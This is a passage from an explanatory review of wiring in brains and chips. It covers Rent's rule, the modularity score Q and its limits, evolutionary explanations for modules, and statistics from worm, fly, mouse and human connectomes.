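On a flat chip, the boundary of a block grows only as n^(1/2), so the average wire length grows as n^(p − 1/2), or n^(1/4) in this example. The same thousandfold growth then makes wires 5.6 times as long. If p were at or below the limit for the space (2/3 in three dimensions, 1/2 in two), the average wire would not have to lengthen in these units. Actual lengths can grow faster, because extra wire also pushes the elements apart.

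### A chip, a worm and two maps of the human brain

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, applied both methods to a standard test circuit for chip design, to the nervous system of *C. elegans*, and to two maps of the human brain. The first map, made from ordinary MRI scans of 259 people, joins two regions if their gray matter volumes vary together from person to person. The second came from diffusion scans of five people.

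| Network | Elements | Topological exponent | Physical exponent | Levels of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 440 gates | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.90 | 4 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 neurons | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.74 | 4 |
| Human, regional volumes | 104 regions | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.83 | 2 |
| Human, diffusion scans | 1,000 regions | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.78 | 3 |

To count the levels of modules, the team divided each network into modules and checked that it was more modular than randomised networks, including ones that kept each node's number of connections. They then tested each module in the same way until they found no further significant divisions. Modules within modules fit with Rent's rule, since a module is a block with few outgoing connections, but the rule does not require them, because a uniform grid follows it exactly and has no natural boundaries.

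The topological dimensions were 3.8 for the chip, 4.4 for the worm, and 4.1 and 4.5 for the human maps, all higher than the dimension of the space the network occupies. For the nervous systems, the difference is only just outside the margins of error for the exponents, whose lower ends are between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 2/3 for a cubic grid. The reported ranges for the dimensions extend below 3, and the estimate for the human diffusion map is 4.5 ± 2.1. A second estimation method gave consistent results.

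Bassett and colleagues conclude from the physical exponents that all four layouts are cost-efficient. The diffusion map supports this well, because its two exponents are equal. The chip does not support it, because its physical exponent is 0.90, far above the minimum of 0.73 and close to the 0.93 of a randomly rewired version. Simulated annealing determined the positions of the chip's gates, so this value reflects that layout more than chips in general.

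A network with a low physical exponent can also have a lot of wire, because the exponent describes how fast outgoing connections accumulate, not how long they are. Bassett and colleagues therefore compared each network's average wire length with the length a formula predicts for an efficient network. The chip and the human maps had 1.6 to 2.0 times the predicted length, but the worm had 28 times, which the team attributes to connections that run the length of the body. Kaiser and Hilgetag had found a layout of the worm's neurons that kept the same connections with 48% less wire, so a near-minimal exponent does not guarantee near-minimal wire. Real layouts still use much less wire than random ones. In *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024), shuffling the positions of neurons roughly doubled the wire in a fly connectome, tripled it in a mouse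 connectome and increased it more than sixfold in a human one.

### What happens when the wires can move

Bassett and colleagues then rewired each network to use as little wire as possible. They kept every element in place, joined them all with the shortest possible tree, and added the next shortest connections until the network had its original number.

| Network | Mean wire length, real | Mean wire length, rewired | Dimension, real | Dimension, rewired | Dimension, random |
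|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| *C. elegans* | 53 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Human, regional volumes | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Human, diffusion scans | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

Lengths are in units of the spacing between elements. The rewired networks used 38% to 97% less wire, and their dimension fell below 3 in every case. Bassett and colleagues infer that natural selection favored a more complex pattern of connections even though it required more wire. They note that high-performance computers have higher Rent exponents than simple memory circuits, and suggest that a higher dimension also gives brains more computing capacity.

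This result follows partly from the method. A network that joins only near neighbours is roughly a grid, and a grid in three-dimensional space has at most three dimensions. The trade-off also applies only when the elements stay in place, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag's searches moved them.

Random networks have the highest dimensions in the table, so a high dimension cannot be valuable in itself either. The worm's estimate of 4.4 is well within the margin of error of its random counterpart's 4.8. The human networks are unusual in that their dimensions fall between those of the grid and the random network, as one would expect from a compromise between short wires and wide-ranging connections.

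### Predicting white matter from one species

Across mammals, white matter volume grows as roughly the 1.2 power of gray matter volume. Bassett and colleagues derived this exponent from the wiring of the human brain alone.

- The number of processing elements is proportional to G, so by Rent's rule, the number of connections that cross the cut is proportional to G^p, where p is the physical exponent.
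- These connections pass through a cross-section of white matter, whose area is proportional to W^(2/3) if brains keep the same shape.
- If every square millimetre of this cross-section holds the same number of connections in all species, then W^(2/3) ∝ G^p.

Raising both sides to the power 3/2 gives

W ∝ G^(3p/2)

The human volume map has a physical exponent of 0.828, which predicts a white matter exponent of 1.24. The diffusion map has a physical exponent of 0.782, which predicts 1.17. Both predictions are within the range of 1.10 to 1.28 found in comparisons between species.

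This is a real prediction, since the team did not use any other species to make it, but it is not very demanding, because any physical exponent between 2/3 and 1 leads to a white matter exponent between 1 and 1.5. Randomly rewired versions of the two human networks would predict 1.31 and 1.39, which are only slightly too high. The volume map also contains only correlations between the sizes of regions, not wires. The third step assumes that axons have the same thickness in every species, but Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred that rodent axons are thicker in species with larger brains.

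The derivation also predicts a lower Rent exponent for the cerebellum (a densely folded structure at the back of the brain) than for the cortex, because white matter grows more slowly with gray matter in the cerebellum. Bassett and colleagues had no cerebellar data to test this.

### Rent's rule in a fly

Each region in the human diffusion map contains roughly 16 million neurons, so the map doesn't show wiring on smaller scales. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) mapped wiring in the fruit fly brain in much finer detail, covering about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. They then compared the brain's anatomical compartments with human-made machines.

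They measured the amount of computation in a compartment by its number of T-bars, the structures that mark where a fly neuron releases transmitter. They measured its outgoing connections by counting the neurons with at least one synapse inside the compartment and one outside. The Rent exponent is usually between 0.5 and 0.7 in machines that engineers pack as tightly as possible, and almost all the fly's compartments fell within the range expected for such machines. The compartments wholly inside the mapped volume contain between 572 and about 630,000 T-bars, so this comparison covers a much wider range of sizes than the worm or human data.

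The ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped region involved in navigation, fell just outside the range. It has about 164,000 T-bars but only 555 neurons, so by this count it can have no more than 555 outgoing connections. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that it falls outside the range because of its cliques. In one clique, 25 neurons all form synapses with one another, adding nearly 33,000 synapses but at most 25 outgoing connections.

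An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a dimension of 2 to 3.3, lower than the values above 4 for worms and humans, but the two studies counted connections differently. Bassett and colleagues counted every connected pair, so an axon with 100 partners outside a block added 100 connections, while Scheffer and colleagues counted that axon once. Their count better reflects the amount of wire, since an axon's partners all share its trunk, but it cannot show whether the fly's network has more than three dimensions in Bassett and colleagues' sense.

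### Is the power law real?

Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues developed a method for choosing which block sizes to include in the fit. They grouped nodes within a given number of steps of each other and recorded the average group size and the average number of outgoing connections. They did the same for 50 randomised versions of the network in which every node kept its number of connections. As the groups grew, the randomised versions began to differ from one another. The team took the group size at which this happened as the limit of Rent's rule, dropped the larger groups and fitted the line again.

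For *C. elegans*, the result depends heavily on which group sizes are included. With all of them, the line explained only 13% of the variation. When group sizes were selected using a threshold for the spread between the randomised versions, the exponent was 0.75 and the line explained 97%. With a slightly stricter threshold, the exponent was 0.92 and the fit was almost perfect. A near-perfect fit is weaker evidence here than it would usually be, because worm neurons are so few steps apart that a handful of group sizes covers the whole network.

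When the team instead repeatedly split the worm's network in half, as Bassett and colleagues had done, it found an exponent of 0.67. Bassett and colleagues had found 0.77 with the same software and nearly the same data, but they had left out the largest blocks. By the formula for D, exponents of 0.67, 0.77 and 0.92 correspond to about 3, 4.3 and 12 dimensions. The worm's wiring may therefore be no more complex than a cubic grid, or far more complex.

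The splitting method also produced straight lines for the randomised networks, so a good fit does not show that a network has any special organisation. The exponent is more informative, because randomising usually raised it. It rose by 44% in one chip circuit but by only 3% in s953, the circuit Bassett and colleagues had used. s953 was the least modular of the five chips tested, so it may be a poor example of how engineers organise a chip.

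Small networks limit all these estimates. Bassett and colleagues fitted the physical exponent only to boxes with fewer than half the nodes, or at most 138 neurons in the worm and 51 regions in the smaller human map. They found that a power law fitted better than exponential, linear or polynomial curves, but this is weak evidence for a power law over so short a range. They add that diffusion scans are biased against long connections, which may have lowered both exponents. In *Resolving Structural Variability in Network Models and the Brain*, Klimm, Bassett and colleagues (2014) reported a topological exponent of 0.745 for a human network of 998 regions, but that network apparently came from the same five people's scans, so the result is not an independent confirmation.

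### A rule that many networks follow

Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, regard the shared rule as convergent design, in which evolution and engineers found the same solution because wire uses up resources in both brains and chips. The rule is too common to support a much stronger conclusion. Scheffer and colleagues note that it holds almost regardless of what a machine computes, and networks that follow it can be very different. In their data, three quarters of all pairs of neurons in the fly are linked by a path with fewer than three neurons in between, while a typical pair in a standard test circuit with about as many elements has 60 gates in between.

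Networks that compute nothing also follow the rule. Papadopoulos, Blinder and colleagues found it in fungi and in the blood vessels on the surface of rodent brains (*Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints*, 2016). Sperry, Telesford and colleagues found it in the London Underground (*Rentian scaling for the measurement of optimal embedding of complex networks*, 2017). Researchers have also estimated Rent exponents for networks of concepts in biomedical texts and networks that describe quantum systems, neither of which has physical wiring.

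The size of the exponent distinguishes these networks better than whether they follow Rent's rule. Blood vessels and fungi have topological exponents of only 0.1 to 0.35, and therefore dimensions of about 1.1 to 1.5. They branch like trees with a few loops and fit easily into a plane. If the measurement is right, a network with an exponent above 2/3 has many more connections between distant parts than blood vessels or fungi do.

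Even a reliable exponent would not prove that a brain minimises wire. *Generative Models for Network Neuroscience* (2017) warns against that inference because many other mechanisms produce the same scaling. Klimm and colleagues compared the human brain network with 13 artificial networks, and the ones whose nodes had positions in the brain tended to resemble it most. Some of these models made connections less likely as the distance between nodes increased, without selecting for computing capacity.

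Researchers also sometimes disagree on what a high exponent means. *Percolation may explain efficiency, robustness, and economy of the brain* treats a lower physical exponent as a sign of efficiency, as in chip design. *Altered brain-wide auditory networks in a zebrafish model of fragile X syndrome* links a higher exponent to more modular groups of neurons, even though a higher exponent means that outgoing connections increase faster with group size. Both studies inferred connections from neural activity rather than using physical wiring.

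Solé and Seoane propose looking at chips designed by machine learning. If these also follow Rent's rule, the habits of human engineers cannot be the reason chips follow it. Any designs that break the rule would be more interesting, since they might reveal ways of organising a computer that neither engineers nor evolution has produced.

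## Why are brain networks built of modules within modules?

Researchers usually look for a network's natural parts by maximising a score called modularity, or Q, because Rent's rule cannot show whether such parts exist. Penalising connections in small simulated networks raises this score sharply, which supports the idea that wiring cost helped make brains modular. The case that it also produced modules within modules is much weaker.

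### Scoring a division

Q compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over all the modules. The network has m edges, of which L lie inside the module, and d is the sum of the edge counts of the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the module. The second is the share that would lie there, on average, if the edges were shuffled but each node kept the same number of edges. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that the score needs a chance term because, without one, the best division would put every node in a single group, which cuts no edges.

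In the six-node network of two triangles joined by one edge, m is 7. Each triangle has L = 3 and d = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and Q is 0.357. Q would be 0 if all six nodes were in a single module, and −0.17 if each node were its own module.

A high score does not guarantee that a network has modules. *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices* gives the example of eight nodes in a line, which contain no clusters. Dividing them into groups of three, two and three gives a Q of 0.378, higher than for the two triangles. Sparse networks tend to score well because they are easy to divide without cutting many edges. Q therefore means little unless it is compared with the Q of randomised networks, ideally ones whose wires are as short as the real network's.

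### Finding the levels, and where the method fails

Finding the division with the highest Q is probably NP-hard, so researchers use approximate methods. Newman's method splits the network in two, then tries to split each part, and stops when no further split would raise the Q of the whole network. This gives only one set of modules, so to find modules within modules, researchers divide each module again and check the result against randomised networks, as Bassett and colleagues did for brains and a chip.

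The check matters because repeated splitting produces a tree of nested groups even when the network has no levels. For example, four triangles in a row, each joined to the next by one edge, split first into two halves and then into four triangles, even though the edge between the halves is no different from the other two edges that join triangles.

Repeated splitting can also stop too early. The line of eight nodes splits into two halves with a Q of 0.357. Splitting either half again lowers Q, so the method never reaches the better division into three groups.

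Very different divisions of a network can have nearly the same Q. In the line of eight, dividing it into two groups of four gives exactly the same Q as dividing it into groups of three, three and two. Large networks can have a great many near-ties, so two runs of a program, or scans of two people, may produce different modules for no important reason.

Maximizing Q also misses small modules in large networks, a fault known as the resolution limit. In a ring of 20 triangles, each joined to the next by a single edge, treating each triangle as a module gives a Q of 0.70, but merging them into ten pairs gives 0.775. This happens because, in a network that large, even one edge between neighbouring triangles is more than expected by chance. Merging pairs raises Q in any ring of more than eight triangles, although the triangles are the same in every ring. A common remedy is to multiply the chance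 term by an adjustable number. Changing that number reveals smaller or larger modules.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation for nested modules, which does not involve wiring, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that complex systems evolve much faster if they are made of stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When the telephone interrupts Hora, he loses only the unit he is working on.

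If the chance of an interruption is p for each part added, the expected number of steps needed to complete an assembly of k parts is

[(1 − p)^(−k) − 1] / p

With p at 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten parts at about 10.6 steps each, or about 1,174 steps in total, so he is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon overestimated this ratio at about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at MIT, traces the error to counting the work lost per interruption instead of per assembly.

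Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often interruptions occur. If p is 0.001, Hora is only 1.5 times as fast, and without any interruptions Hora is 11% slower because of the extra assemblies. Simon warned against taking the numerical estimate seriously. He concluded that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends on the number of stable intermediate forms.

The parable fits nervous systems only loosely, because evolution modifies brains that already work rather than assembling them from loose parts. A better analogy may be that a harmful mutation in a modular brain damages one part and leaves the others working. This requires the links between parts to be weak as well as few. Simon hoped that most complex systems were "nearly decomposable" in this sense. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers calls that assumption a little optimistic, because links that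 cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

### Goals that change in parts

Simon's argument explains why modules might be useful in the long run, but natural selection favours what helps an organism now. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules arise when an organism's goals keep changing but the new goals share parts with the old ones. For example, a circuit that receives two pairs of inputs might first have to report whether the inputs differ in both pairs, and later whether they differ in either pair. If a separate module compares each pair, the circuit can switch goals with a small change where the modules' outputs combine, whereas a circuit without modules may need changes throughout.

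This pressure is absent when the goal is fixed. In *Facilitated Variation*, simulated circuits of logic gates evolved a non-modular design when the goal stayed the same, even though the goal could be broken into parts. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) found the same effect of changing goals in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Evolution was also much faster when goals changed than when the goal stayed constant.

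The evidence from nature is indirect. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, according to a 2007 study by Parter and colleagues. But nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change often enough.

Changing goals do not always produce modularity in simulations either. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, gene networks faced alternating targets, as a host does when its parasites evolve. No combination of settings made the networks more modular, even when the antagonistic coevolution involved only half of each network's output.

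### Charging evolved networks for connections

Selection for lower connection cost could, as a side effect, produce modules in an unchanging environment. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this with simulated evolution in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). Their networks received an eight-pixel image and had to determine whether certain patterns were present in both the left and right halves, so the task had two separable parts. Each network had at most 23 nodes, including the inputs, and its score was the share of the 256 possible images it classified correctly.

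Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials with a connection cost and 50 without. Each trial evolved a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with random mutations that added, removed or altered connections. The cost was the sum of the squared connection lengths, after an algorithm had placed the inner nodes to minimize that sum. The cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so performance mattered more.

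| Result | With connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Median share of correct answers | 100% | 98% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
| Trials in which single nodes solved each half perfectly | 39% | 0% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 3 | 65 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 12 | 222.5 |

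The last two rows come from separate runs, in which networks that had solved one task perfectly had to evolve to solve the other. The cost seems to have helped evolution find good networks in the first place. The team needed 110 trials with the cost, and 320 without it, to obtain 50 perfect networks for the "both halves" task.

The difference in Q is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that evolved with the cost had fewer connections, and sparse networks tend to have a high Q. Clune and colleagues found that networks with lower connection costs were more modular even among randomly generated networks that had not evolved to perform a task. The separation of the left and right inputs is stronger evidence, since a sparse network could still mix them.

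The length of connections may not matter much here. Penalising the number of connections, regardless of length, had a similar effect, and so did randomising the positions of the inputs. Modules did not evolve when mutations merely removed connections more often than they added them, so selection for low wiring cost was necessary. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports a smaller role for sparseness. In its simulated gene networks, sparseness amplified the modularity that arose when selection favoured a second target.

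In an unchanging environment, wiring cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective. Combining the two produced more than either alone.

Clune and colleagues then had networks detect whether any four pixels were black, a task that cannot be divided into halves. Penalizing connections still raised Q, though less than on the divisible task. Saving connections can thus make a network modular even when its task has no separate parts.

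### Does the cost also create a hierarchy?

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiment to a task with nested parts. Networks had to combine eight inputs in pairs, compare the results, and combine those again. Across 30 trials with a connection cost and 30 without, networks that evolved with the cost were more modular and hierarchical, and they more often solved the intermediate steps separately. They also adapted faster to related tasks.

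However, Mengistu and colleagues' hierarchy score measures how unevenly influence is spread across nodes, not whether modules contain smaller modules. A node's influence depends on how much of the network can be reached through its outgoing connections, with nearby nodes counting for more. A network scores high if a few nodes have far more influence than the rest. When the team added selection against modularity, Q fell to the level of networks without a connection cost, but the hierarchy score stayed higher than theirs. With so little modularity, the networks selected against it are very unlikely to have had nested modules.

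Sparseness complicates this result too. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections and found that those with lower connection costs were usually more hierarchical. They acknowledge that sparseness could explain some or even all of the faster adaptation. Every task they used was hierarchical, so the experiments do not show whether a connection cost produces hierarchy in other tasks. Nested modules in the literal sense have not yet been tested as directly.

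### A study in which cost fell but modularity did not rise

*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, 2026) reports a different relation between cost and modularity. A reservoir is a network with random, fixed internal connections, so training adjusts only how its output is read. Dehghani evolved populations of 300 reservoirs to predict a chaotic wave equation, selecting only for accuracy.

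The average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29, quickly at first and then more slowly. Average modularity hardly changed, and most networks stayed in a narrow band around 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the lowest modularity in the population and 1 is the highest. The best combinations of cost and modularity lay along the bottom of the cost range and showed no trade-off between the two. Dehghani concludes that selection keeps modularity at an intermediate level and minimises cost within that band.

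But the band is intermediate only on the rescaled axis. The raw Q values ran from −0.028 to 0.036, so 0.44 corresponds to a Q of almost exactly zero. The networks had essentially no modules in any generation. Evolution could not have produced any, because it adjusted only five general settings, such as the number of nodes and the average number of connections, and a random procedure drew the connections.

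The study's cost measure combined the total strength of the connections, their density and the average path length. It did not include wire length, because the nodes had no positions in space. The study therefore does not contradict Clune and colleagues, who let evolution choose individual connections and selected directly for low cost. It does show that cost can fall a lot without the network becoming modular if connections are placed at random.

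### What modules do to activity

Modules also affect how activity spreads through a network, which may be another reason brains have them, besides wiring cost. Suppose each edge in the six-node network pulls the activity of its two nodes together at a rate proportional to the difference between them. Differences within a triangle then fade about seven times as fast as the difference between the two triangles, because only one edge joins them. If one more edge connected two of these six-node networks, the difference between the networks would fade even more slowly.

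Nested modules can support activity on several timescales at once. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists this among the benefits of modularity, since some modules can handle long-term goals while others control brief actions.

Nesting might also help a brain avoid both silence and runaway activity. In a uniform network without inhibition, activity dies out if each active neuron triggers fewer than one other on average, and spreads everywhere if it triggers more than one. Activity stays moderate only in a narrow range of conditions between the two. In a modular network, activity can sustain itself inside a densely connected module while the sparse links between modules keep it from spreading. With several levels, activity could fill a small module but not the larger one around it, or the larger one but not the whole brain. This should widen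 the range of conditions for moderate activity. Inhibitory neurons make the outcome harder to predict, as a more realistic model shows.

Liang, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Less is more*, simulated 50,000 spiking neurons on a flat sheet, four fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory. The sheet had 100 square modules of 500 neurons each. At first, any two neurons had a 0.17% chance of being connected, so each neuron had about 85 partners. Liang and colleagues then replaced connections between modules with connections inside them, step by step, until the density inside a module approached 17%. Each neuron still had about 85 partners, but nearly all of them were now close by. Random noise drove the network for the first 200 milliseconds, after which it received no outside input.

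Wire length and firing rates both fell steeply. In the random network, neurons fired irregularly and independently. Once at least 99% of the connections between modules had moved, each module instead produced bursts of firing, called avalanches, separated by silence. Avalanche sizes roughly followed a power law, with many more small avalanches than large ones. Many neuroscientists regard this pattern as a sign that a network is near the boundary between two kinds of activity.

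The modular network responded more strongly than the random one when the team briefly stimulated 1% of its neurons. Its response also varied over a wider range of stimulus strengths. In the random network, the stimulus that produced 90% of the full range of response was about 70 times as strong as the one that produced 10%. In the modular network, it was about 240 times as strong when measured by firing rate, and about 530 times when measured by voltage.

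But modules did not make the activity easier to sustain. An isolated module with a density above about 17% usually fell silent, because its neurons fired together and then all stopped. In denser versions of the whole network, activity could die out if the links between modules were too weak. The few remaining long connections may restart a silent module. The model has only one level of modules, so it cannot show whether nesting widens the range of conditions for sustained activity. It also leaves out the delay along axons.

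Modules don't necessarily make a network slower. In *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small networks whose units cancel the predictable parts of one another's input. Modular versions with far fewer connections matched fully connected ones in speed, energy use and the ability to detect a hidden signal. Because the team imposed the modules, this shows that a network can be modular without doing worse on these measures, but not that selection would favour modularity.

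### Modular wiring without modular function

The modules on a brain map may not each have their own job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modules specialise, using artificial networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received one handwritten digit as input. The correct answer depended on both digits, but each module needed only one bit of information from the other, whether the other digit was odd or even, so in principle it could specialise in its own digit.

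Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For two equal and fully connected modules,

Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

which has a maximum of 0.5 when no connections join them. They measured specialisation in three ways: by how well each digit could be identified from one module's activity, by how much was lost when a module was disabled, and by how closely a module's activity followed one digit alone.

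On all three measures, the modules were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would usually consider very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. By the formula, at a Q of 0.4, 11% of the possible connections between the modules exist, or about 69 of the 625 from one module to the other. That is far more than the task needs to transmit one bit, so each module can also carry information about the other's digit, which may explain the weak specialisation.

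Specialisation also depended on the task and the available resources. Modules did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same, since knowing one digit then usually revealed the other. They specialised more when one module saw digits and the other saw letters, when they had few neurons, or when there were few connections between them. When both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared when a module became too small to identify both digits by itself.

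The experiment shows that a high Q is not enough to establish that modules have specialised functions. It does not show that modules in brains lack them, because these networks are tiny and brain areas differ in ways that the two modules did not, such as their cell types. Another reason for caution is that connection cost produced modules in Clune and colleagues' indivisible task, which had no separate subtasks. To find out what a module does, researchers have to record its activity or disable it, and even these methods may give different answers at different moments. In Béna and Goodman's networks, specialisation changed over time as information passed between the modules.

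## What rules do maps of every connection reveal?

Maps that trace individual neurons in flies, mice and humans show that neurons connect mostly to others nearby and that a few have far more partners than the rest. A model built from these two facts reproduces much of a network's overall structure but is much worse at predicting which particular neurons connect.

### The maps that exist

Researchers mapped the roundworm *C. elegans* first, nearly 40 years ago, by tracing its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, in the review *Connectomes*). Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its errors. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's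 *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and correcting the software's tracing took about 44 person-years.

Maps of mammalian brains cover only fragments. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped about a cubic millimetre containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before cutting the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, they recorded the activity of about 76,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They have corrected the tracing for only some of the neurons. The human fragment is a thin piece of cortex from the temporal lobe.

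In *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, Salova and Kovács analysed both mammal fragments and the partial fly map that Scheffer and colleagues used to study Rent's rule. For the mouse and the fly, Salova and Kovács kept only neurons that appeared to lie entirely inside the mapped tissue.

| Map | Neurons | Connections | Synapses | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
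| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | 3,242 | about 10,000 | 3.6% |
| Female fly, whole brain (at least 5 synapses per connection) | 127,978 | 2.6 million | about 33 million | 0.016% |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,391 | 25.6 million | about 125 million | 0.09% |
| Fly, part of the central brain | 16,804 | 1.9 million* | 9.1 million | 1.4%* |
| Mouse, cortex fragment | 6,548 | 111,636* | 163,188 | 0.52%* |
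| Human, cortex fragment | 15,730 | 74,934* | 115,165 | 0.06%* |

*Each connected pair counts once, regardless of signal direction, which can make the density up to twice as high as in the other rows. These densities were calculated from the paper's counts of neurons and connections. The paper's own density column does not match those counts.

The two whole-brain fly maps differ almost sixfold in density, largely because one leaves out weak connections. Connections in the male map average about five synapses each, so a five-synapse threshold would remove many of these connections.

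The male fly has about 550 times as many neurons as the worm. Its average neuron sends signals to 154 others, only 14 times as many as the worm's 11, so its connection density is nearly 40 times lower. At the worm's density, the average fly neuron would send signals to about 5,900 others. Two species are too few to establish a scaling exponent, but they fit the pattern in mammals, where larger brains also seem to be less densely connected.

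The density of a fragment depends heavily on how researchers choose its neurons. Lin and colleagues list a density of 5.4% for an earlier map of 111 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, ten times the figure for the 6,548 neurons in the table. A small block contains mostly close neighbours, which are the most likely to connect. The human figure is probably too low because only 967 of the 15,730 neurons lie wholly inside the fragment, so most have lost some of their branches.

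### How fast connections thin out with distance

In the female fly, fewer than 3% of neuron pairs have branches within 50 micrometres of each other, but those pairs account for 71% of all connections. These pairs are therefore about 80 times as likely to connect as pairs further apart.

Salova and Kovács found that the chance of a connection falls roughly exponentially with distance:

p(d) ∝ e^(−d/d₀)

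where d is the distance between two neurons and d₀ sets how fast the chance falls. They estimated d₀ at about 25 micrometres in the fly, 53 in the mouse and 91 in the human fragment. In the mouse, the chance halves every 37 micrometres.

The three values are nearly the same when expressed as multiples of a typical cell body's radius, at 10, 10 and 12. This agreement is striking for such different animals, but the human value rises to 15 if the fit includes the longest distances, which the edges of the fragment distort. The measure of position also matters because a fly's cell bodies lie in a layer around the outside of the brain, far from most of the branches. Salova and Kovács therefore used the average position of each neuron's whole surface.

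Connections between brain areas also thin out exponentially with distance, but much more slowly. An earlier estimate of d₀ for these connections in the mouse is about 2.2 millimetres, which is longer than the whole mapped fragment. We can therefore learn almost nothing about white matter from a neuron-level map of this size.

### Neurons with many partners, and connections with many synapses

In the mouse fragment, the median neuron has 23 partners and the best-connected one has 881, or 13% of the neurons. In the human fragment, the figures are 6 and 138. Salova and Kovács report that the number of partners per neuron varies widely but does not follow a power law.

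Well-connected neurons also tend to connect to one another, a pattern called a rich club. Lin and colleagues put about 30% of the female fly's neurons in this club, compared with 11 neurons, or 4%, in the worm. Two club members in the fly are 5.4 times as likely to connect as two neurons chosen at random, mostly because club members have many partners. Their connection rate is only a few percent higher than in shuffled networks where each neuron keeps the same number of partners. This small excess disappears when the shuffled networks also keep the connection rates within and between the fly's 78 brain regions, so the regional wiring can largely explain it.

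The fly brain stays connected even without its hubs. When Lin and colleagues deleted neurons from most to least connected, the two hemispheres remained linked until about 60% of the neurons were gone.

The number of synapses in a connection varies even more than the number of partners. In the female fly, it ranges from the threshold of 5 to 2,358 and averages 12.6. Worm connections have between 1 and 36. Connected pairs in the mouse and human fragments average only about 1.5 synapses, but their connections may still be strong. Scheffer and colleagues point out that flies strengthen a connection by adding synapses, whereas vertebrates can make the synapses larger.

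### Loops of two and three neurons

If one neuron in the female fly sends signals to another, there is a 13.8% chance that the second sends signals back. Whether that is high depends on the null model used for comparison.

| What the null model keeps | Two-way connections in the fly, relative to the null model | Clustering in the fly, relative to the null model |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 858 times | 144 times |
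| Each neuron's number of partners | 44 times | 7.6 times |
| Connection rates in two distance zones | 46 times | 10.9 times |
| Connection rates within and between brain regions | 7 times | 2.9 times |

The figure of 858, like the fly's high small-worldness coefficient, mostly reflects how sparsely the fly's brain is connected. Accounting for which regions the neurons connect removes most of the excess but still leaves a sevenfold one. In the worm, two-way connections are five times as common as in randomized networks that keep each neuron's number of partners, but in the 111-neuron mouse map they are only 1.3 times as common.

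The most common two-way connection in the fly brain joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, which can limit the first neuron's activity. Lin and colleagues report in the preprint of their study that pairs of neurons that excite each other are rarer than chance would predict. Mutual excitation could easily grow out of control, so this pattern may serve to keep activity stable rather than to save wiring.

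Among groups of three neurons, the feedforward loop, in which neuron A signals to B and C and B also signals to C, is more common than chance. Cycles in which A signals to B, B to C and C back to A are also more common than chance across the whole brain, but rarer than chance within most single regions. Open patterns, with only two one-way connections among the three neurons, are rarer than chance. This is partly the same finding, because if each neuron keeps its number of partners, any extra closed or two-way patterns leave fewer open ones.

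### Is touching enough?

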